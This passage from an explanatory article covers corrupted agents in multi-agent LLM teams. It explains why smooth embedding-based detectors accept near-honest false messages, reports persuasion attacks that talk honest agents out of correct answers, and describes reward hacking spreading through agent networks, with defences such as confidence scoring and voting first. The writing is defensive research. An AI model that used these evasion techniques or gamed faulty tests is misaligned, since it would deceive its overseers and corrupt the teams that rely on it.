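Comparing pairs is less safe. The attacker may be able to influence the judge in all 15 pairs that contain a corrupted message. If software then merges linked answers automatically, one corrupted message that the judge marks as equivalent to both "pay" and "hold" can connect the two groups. The software can prevent this by requiring all answers in a group to match each other. A corrupted message may still join an honest group, but it can't put two honest answers in the same group if the judge marks them as different.

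## Persuasive text that stays close to honest text

A corrupted agent can change what other agents believe by sending a message that passes for an honest one, without deceiving a judge or tampering with a vote. Detectors such as G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN try to catch harmful messages by embedding the agents' messages and looking for outliers. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (Zhang, Zheng and Chen, 2026) proves that a smooth detector of this kind has to accept every message close enough to an honest one.

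### What a smooth detector has to accept

The detector gives each embedding a score and accepts the message if the score is at least 0. Suppose the score has a Lipschitz bound of L, and every honest message scores at least γ. Then:

> The detector accepts every message whose embedding lies within γ / L of the embedding of an honest message.

This holds because a message at distance d from an honest one scores at most L × d lower. The honest message scores at least γ, so the other message scores at least γ − L × d. If d is at most γ / L, that score is at least 0, and the detector accepts the message.

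With γ = 2 and L = 4, the radius is 0.5, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.875 for embeddings of length 1. A false message gets through if its similarity to any honest message is at least 0.875. The reversed study-drug instruction in Frias's audit was well within that range.

Dividing the margin by L gives the radius within which changes to the input cannot change a classifier's decision. When the classifier is a detector, an attacker can alter a text it accepts as honest by anything less than that radius without being detected.

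Zhang and colleagues argue that the usual training makes this room large. If the false messages in the training data look very different from the honest ones, a detector can separate them without drawing a tight boundary around the honest ones. Tightening the boundary would cause more false alarms, because new honest messages also differ from old ones. The theorem does not establish how large the radius is for a given detector or whether any text inside it does harm, so experiments would have to test both.

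### How two detectors fared

Zhang and colleagues tested teams of agents on general knowledge (MMLU), school arithmetic (GSM8K) and reasoning puzzles (BBH). Corrupted agents tried to steer each team towards a wrong answer, using three kinds of attack whose messages stay close to honest ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for teams running on Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the three attacks.

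| | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 65.0 | 87.2 | 67.0 |
| Attack, no defence | 38.8 | 58.6 | 38.3 |
| Attack, G-Safeguard | 39.3 | 66.7 | 23.3 |
| Attack, GUARDIAN | 32.6 | 46.2 | 20.2 |
| Attack, token-level confidence | 52.7 | 77.7 | 56.0 |

Across three models and three tasks, GUARDIAN did worse than no defence in seven of the nine combinations, and G-Safeguard did worse in three. This can happen if a detector removes honest agents and leaves the corrupted ones with more influence. But with Qwen3 4B on arithmetic, both detectors raised accuracy under attack from about 81% to between 87 and 89%.

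The distances between messages, which Zhang and colleagues measured as one minus cosine similarity, help explain the failures. False messages were on average 0.236 away from honest ones in the obvious attacks used in earlier work, but only 0.156 to 0.205 away in the three new attacks. Honest messages that favoured different answers were 0.152 to 0.239 apart, and in two of the three attacks they were farther from each other than from the false messages. A detector strict enough to remove the false messages would probably have removed honest disagreement too.

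Attacks that stay close to honest text do less harm. Without a defence, the obvious attack lowered accuracy on MMLU to 21.4%, while the three new ones lowered it to between 37 and 40%. An attacker who could choose the most harmful of the four would have lowered accuracy to 21.4% against an undefended team and 30.2% against a team using either detector, so by that measure the detectors still help a little.

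### Confidence in each token

Zhang and colleagues propose a defence based on the sending model's confidence in its words, which embeddings leave out. For each token, the model assigns a probability p to every possible option. The entropy, −Σ p × log p, measures how spread out these probabilities are. It is 0.06 if one token has 99% and another 1%, and 0.69 if two tokens have 50% each. The defence averages the entropy of the most uncertain tokens in a message and treats a high average as low confidence. It then either withholds the message or attaches the confidence score and adds an instruction for the receiving model to discount uncertain messages.

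This gave the highest accuracy under attack in all nine combinations and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points when there was no attack. Against the most harmful of the four attacks on MMLU, accuracy was 46.8%, compared with 30.2% for the detectors. That is still far below the 65% of a team that is not under attack.

The confidence signal also fades quickly. Zhang and colleagues rated how well it separated corrupted agents from honest ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is presumably no better than guessing. Without any filtering, confidence scored 0.83 in the first round, 0.66 in the second and 0.55 in the third. The embedding signal was weak from the start and fell from 0.60 to 0.50. Honest agents had begun to repeat the false content, so their messages came to resemble those of the corrupted agents. When the defence began withholding low-confidence messages in the first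 round, confidence still scored 0.75 in the third.

A more serious limitation is that the defence needs each agent's probabilities. In these experiments, the corrupted agents were ordinary models with malicious instructions, and the defence could read their probabilities directly. An agent running on an attacker's own computer can report false probabilities or send text written by a person. The attacks were also designed to evade defences based on embeddings, so the results don't show how well confidence would work against an attacker who targets it. And an honest model that has read a forged document may repeat the forgery with complete confidence.

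### Why a better distance wouldn't close the gap

If the two payment messages whose account numbers differ only in the order of two digits have embeddings 0.1 apart, then with L = 4 the detector's scores for them differ by at most 0.4. So if the honest message scores 2, the false one scores at least 1.6 and passes easily. But the accounts agent has to treat the two messages completely differently, because the false one sends the money to a fraudster. A competent reader must react strongly to small differences that barely change a smooth detector's score.

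A better encoder could place the two account numbers far apart, but it still couldn't determine which one belongs to the supplier, because that depends on the bank's records and not on the wording. An honest colleague may have sent the same text about a different invoice, which would put the false message at distance zero from an honest one.

When messages are vectors, a small distance between the corrupted message and the honest one often limits the harm. If every number in a distributor's report is off by half a unit, the receiving distributor orders slightly wrong amounts. Text has no such link between the size of a change and its consequences. A false claim can share its topic, tone and nearly all its words with a true one, and the harm depends on how it affects the reader.

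### Agents talked out of correct answers

*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) measured that effect directly. Three agents answered a question, then read each other's answers and revised their own, for three rounds in total. One of the three was an adversary that defended a fixed wrong answer. With GPT-3.5, the accuracy of the majority fell by 20 to 30 percentage points between the first round and the last, depending on the subject, and the share of honest agents that agreed with the adversary rose by 28 to 40 points. GPT-4o resisted much better, with accuracy changing by between −6 and +9 points and agreement with the adversary falling.

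An adversary trained to persuade can do more damage. In *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026), one trained persuader lowered the accuracy of three honest agents' majority vote from 69% to 25%, even though its own vote didn't count. Extra training for the honest agents largely removed the effect.

Honest agents also mislead each other. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed ten teams of three honest agents from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. On three sets of questions, they compared a majority vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common-sense questions. Many of these changes were within the margin of error, but one team fell from 40% to 28%. *SLMJury* (2026) reports a similar pattern for three copies of a small model that judged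 answers. When the copies disagreed at first, wrong peers persuaded the correct one to change its verdict in 35 to 40% of cases.

Even a poor argument can have this effect. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, found that readers adopted a persuader's answer 46% of the time when they saw only its message and 66% of the time when they also saw its reasoning. The rate was 62% when meaningless filler of the same length replaced the reasoning. Readers that reasoned before replying were somewhat harder to sway, by 3 to 10 percentage points on factual questions.

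Asking an agent to explain why it changed its mind may not help either, because in many cases the agent seems to decide before it writes the explanation. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents that had just read their peers' messages and made them answer before they could write any reasoning. Of the agents that went on to change their answer, 49 to 65%, depending on the model, already gave the new one when interrupted. The figure was 13 to 35% when agents reconsidered a question without seeing their peers' messages.

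Most of these experiments used small or old models, and newer ones may change their answers less readily, at least on matters of opinion. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, gave 50 opinion questions to committees of two or three models, including versions of GPT-5.6. The models often wrote that they strongly agreed with each other, but their final choice matched their initial one in 92 to 97% of comparisons. However, none of the models was trying to mislead the others, and opinion questions have no right answer, so these results can't show whether a model would abandon a correct answer.

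### When persuasion leads to the truth

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on the other side. In the experiments, two models that had read a story argued for opposite answers to a question about it. The judge hadn't read the story, but software marked which of the debaters' quotations appeared in it. Language-model judges picked the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

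Khan and colleagues then made the debaters more persuasive, and the model judges became more accurate. Persuasive skill helped both sides, but it helped the debater with the true answer more. But when a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, more persuasive advisers made the judges less accurate.

Both findings matter for the accounts agent. If only one colleague has noticed the changed bank account, a debate lets that colleague quote the supplier's usual account details, which software can check. That one quotation could outweigh eight recommendations to pay, which cannot happen in a vote. But the debate needs an opponent who knows the claim is false and is about as skilled as the liar. If all the honest colleagues have missed the change, the corrupted one is in the same position as the single adviser. Khan and colleagues report average accuracy, so even with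 a suitable opponent, the right decision on any particular invoice is not guaranteed.

Mixing different models may make a team harder to mislead. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, studied teams of three on difficult mathematics problems. They measured how often at least one honest agent ended with a wrong answer on problems that every honest agent had solved at first. In a team of three honest Llama 3.1 70B agents, this happened 13.6% of the time. The rate rose to 30.8% when one of the three became an adversary, and fell to 6.1% when a different model, gpt-oss-120b, replaced one of the two remaining honest agents.

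Diversity may not explain all of this improvement. The newcomer is probably better at mathematics than the agent it replaced, and the figure counts errors by both honest agents, including the newcomer. With GPT-4.1 as the honest model, the adversary made hardly any difference, but the newcomer still lowered the rate from 9.1% to 5.4%. A newcomer can also be the corrupted agent. With no other adversary present, the honest agents finished with 42% of their answers correct in an all-Llama team, 71% with an honest newcomer and 22% with a corrupted one.

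### How one corrupted agent becomes five

Persuasion also undermines guarantees that don't depend on distance. The vote condition of the Ablated Message Ensemble allows a corrupted message to contain anything, but it assumes a limit on how many messages are corrupted. If ten agents all read each other's messages, one corrupted agent may influence everything the other nine write in the next round. On a ring, where each agent reads only its two neighbours' messages, the influence spreads more slowly. Counting the corrupted agent, it can reach 3 agents after one round, 5 after two and 2t + 1 after t rounds, until it reaches all ten.

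A certificate has to treat all of these agents as corrupted, because nothing limits how much a message can change what an honest language model writes next. With nine messages, a majority guarantee tolerates at most four corrupted senders. If the agents on the ring vote after two rounds, a single corrupted agent can affect up to five of the nine messages, so the guarantee can fail. Two corrupted agents at different points on the ring can affect six messages in one round.

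Sensors that use W-MSR, the trimming rule for temperatures, avoid this problem. Under that rule's guarantee, an honest sensor that receives a false reading still counts as honest in the next round. Agents that exchange text have no comparable update rule.

An agent that has read a lie may still give the right answer. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the attackers got the answer they wanted in 18% of cases when the agents formed a chain and in 48% when every agent read every other agent's messages. Even the higher figure is well below the worst case that a certificate has to assume.

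*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how behaviour spreads through much larger teams. The agents solved programming problems that included a faulty test that only rule-breaking code could pass. When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the record listed as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

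Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbours. Every network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Among the remaining 191, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds when the planted honest agents stayed silent. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

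The planted cheater had only six neighbours, about 3% of the 191, so most of the first 11% must have had another reason to cheat. Vaid found one in a separate experiment, where some agents cheated after seeing honest teammates fail the test. A cheat also differs from a false statement about an invoice because it gives other agents a method that works, while a false statement affects them only if they believe it. Still, a change in a few agents in these networks reached many others without anyone needing to argue for anything.

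The experiments also suggest that a detector may achieve little if it labels a message but leaves it where others can read it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents who saw it went on to cheat. Warnings helped more, as cheating reached 12% after three rounds instead of 30% when the honest agents in the networks pointed out the faulty test. The choice of model mattered most, since agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where they saw an accepted cheat.

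### Voting before discussion

A team can keep the number of affected messages at one by having every agent commit to an answer before it reads anyone else's, then counting those answers. The team then loses whatever it would have gained by talking.

According to Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, agents often lose little accuracy by voting on their first answers instead of debating. They gave seven sets of questions to teams of five agents and tried debates of two, three and five rounds with three ways of passing messages. With Qwen2.5 7B, average accuracy was 72.1% for a single agent, 73.8% for the best form of debate and 76.9% for a simple vote on the first answers. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%.

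The first of these comparisons depends heavily on the simple arithmetic task, where the Qwen vote got 99% right and the debate with the best overall average got 76%. Without that task, both average about 73%. With Llama, the vote stays roughly two points ahead of the best debate.

Choi and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. They model an agent's belief as a tally of answers. Suppose the tally is 6 for the right answer and 4 for wrong ones, so the agent gives the right answer with probability 0.6. It then reads five answers, including its own, from agents with the same belief, and adds them to the tally. On average three of the five are right, which makes the new belief (6 + 3) / (10 + 5), or 0.6 again. A single debate can raise or lower the belief, but its expected value stays the same, which makes the process a martingale. The theorem assumes that the agents being read have,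 on average, the same belief as the reader.

A corrupted agent breaks that condition. If one of the five always gives a wrong answer, the expected number of right answers drops to 2.4, and the belief falls to 8.4 / 15, or 0.56, then to about 0.53 after another round. In this model, discussion with a corrupted member makes an honest agent steadily worse, whereas a vote on first answers loses only one vote.

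Agents in the model only count answers and don't consider the arguments for them, so the model can't represent a team in which one member finds the flaw in everyone else's reasoning. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, studied a task where this seems to happen. Their agents solved logic puzzles about who is lying, and discussed the characters in each puzzle one at a time. On puzzles with four characters, the share of fully correct solutions rose from 17% before the debate to 69% after it. On puzzles with eight, it rose from 3% to 36%.

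Those gains are much larger than any in the work of Choi and colleagues. Some of the improvement may come from the extra time the agents had to think, since a before-and-after comparison can't separate that from the effect of talking. An agent can also check a proposed solution to these puzzles against the clues. Even so, when most of the team was wrong, the two strongest models corrected themselves only 30 to 34% of the time, and one weak model 3.6% of the time.

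Batra and colleagues did control for thinking time, by having some agents reconsider their answers alone for the same number of rounds. Debate improved on the initial vote by 1.2 percentage points for two models and by an inconclusive 0.5 points for the third. Compared with reconsidering alone, it also made the three agents 3.1 to 7.4 points more likely to all agree on a wrong answer. In longer debates on questions where the agents had disagreed at first, three agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they reconsidered alone. A unanimous vote after a long discussion is therefore hardly more informative than one agent's opinion.

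So voting first seems the better default when each agent can work out the answer alone. It works badly when the decisive facts are spread across several agents or only one has noticed the problem, which are the cases where a team most needs to talk.

The accounts agent could combine the two by limiting what the discussion can change. It first collects and counts all nine recommendations, before any colleague has read another's. The colleagues then discuss the invoice, which can change "pay" to "ask a human" but not "hold" to "pay". A colleague who has spotted the changed bank account can try to convince the others. Any payment still needs enough votes from before the discussion, so persuasive corrupted colleagues can use the discussion to delay a payment but not to obtain one.
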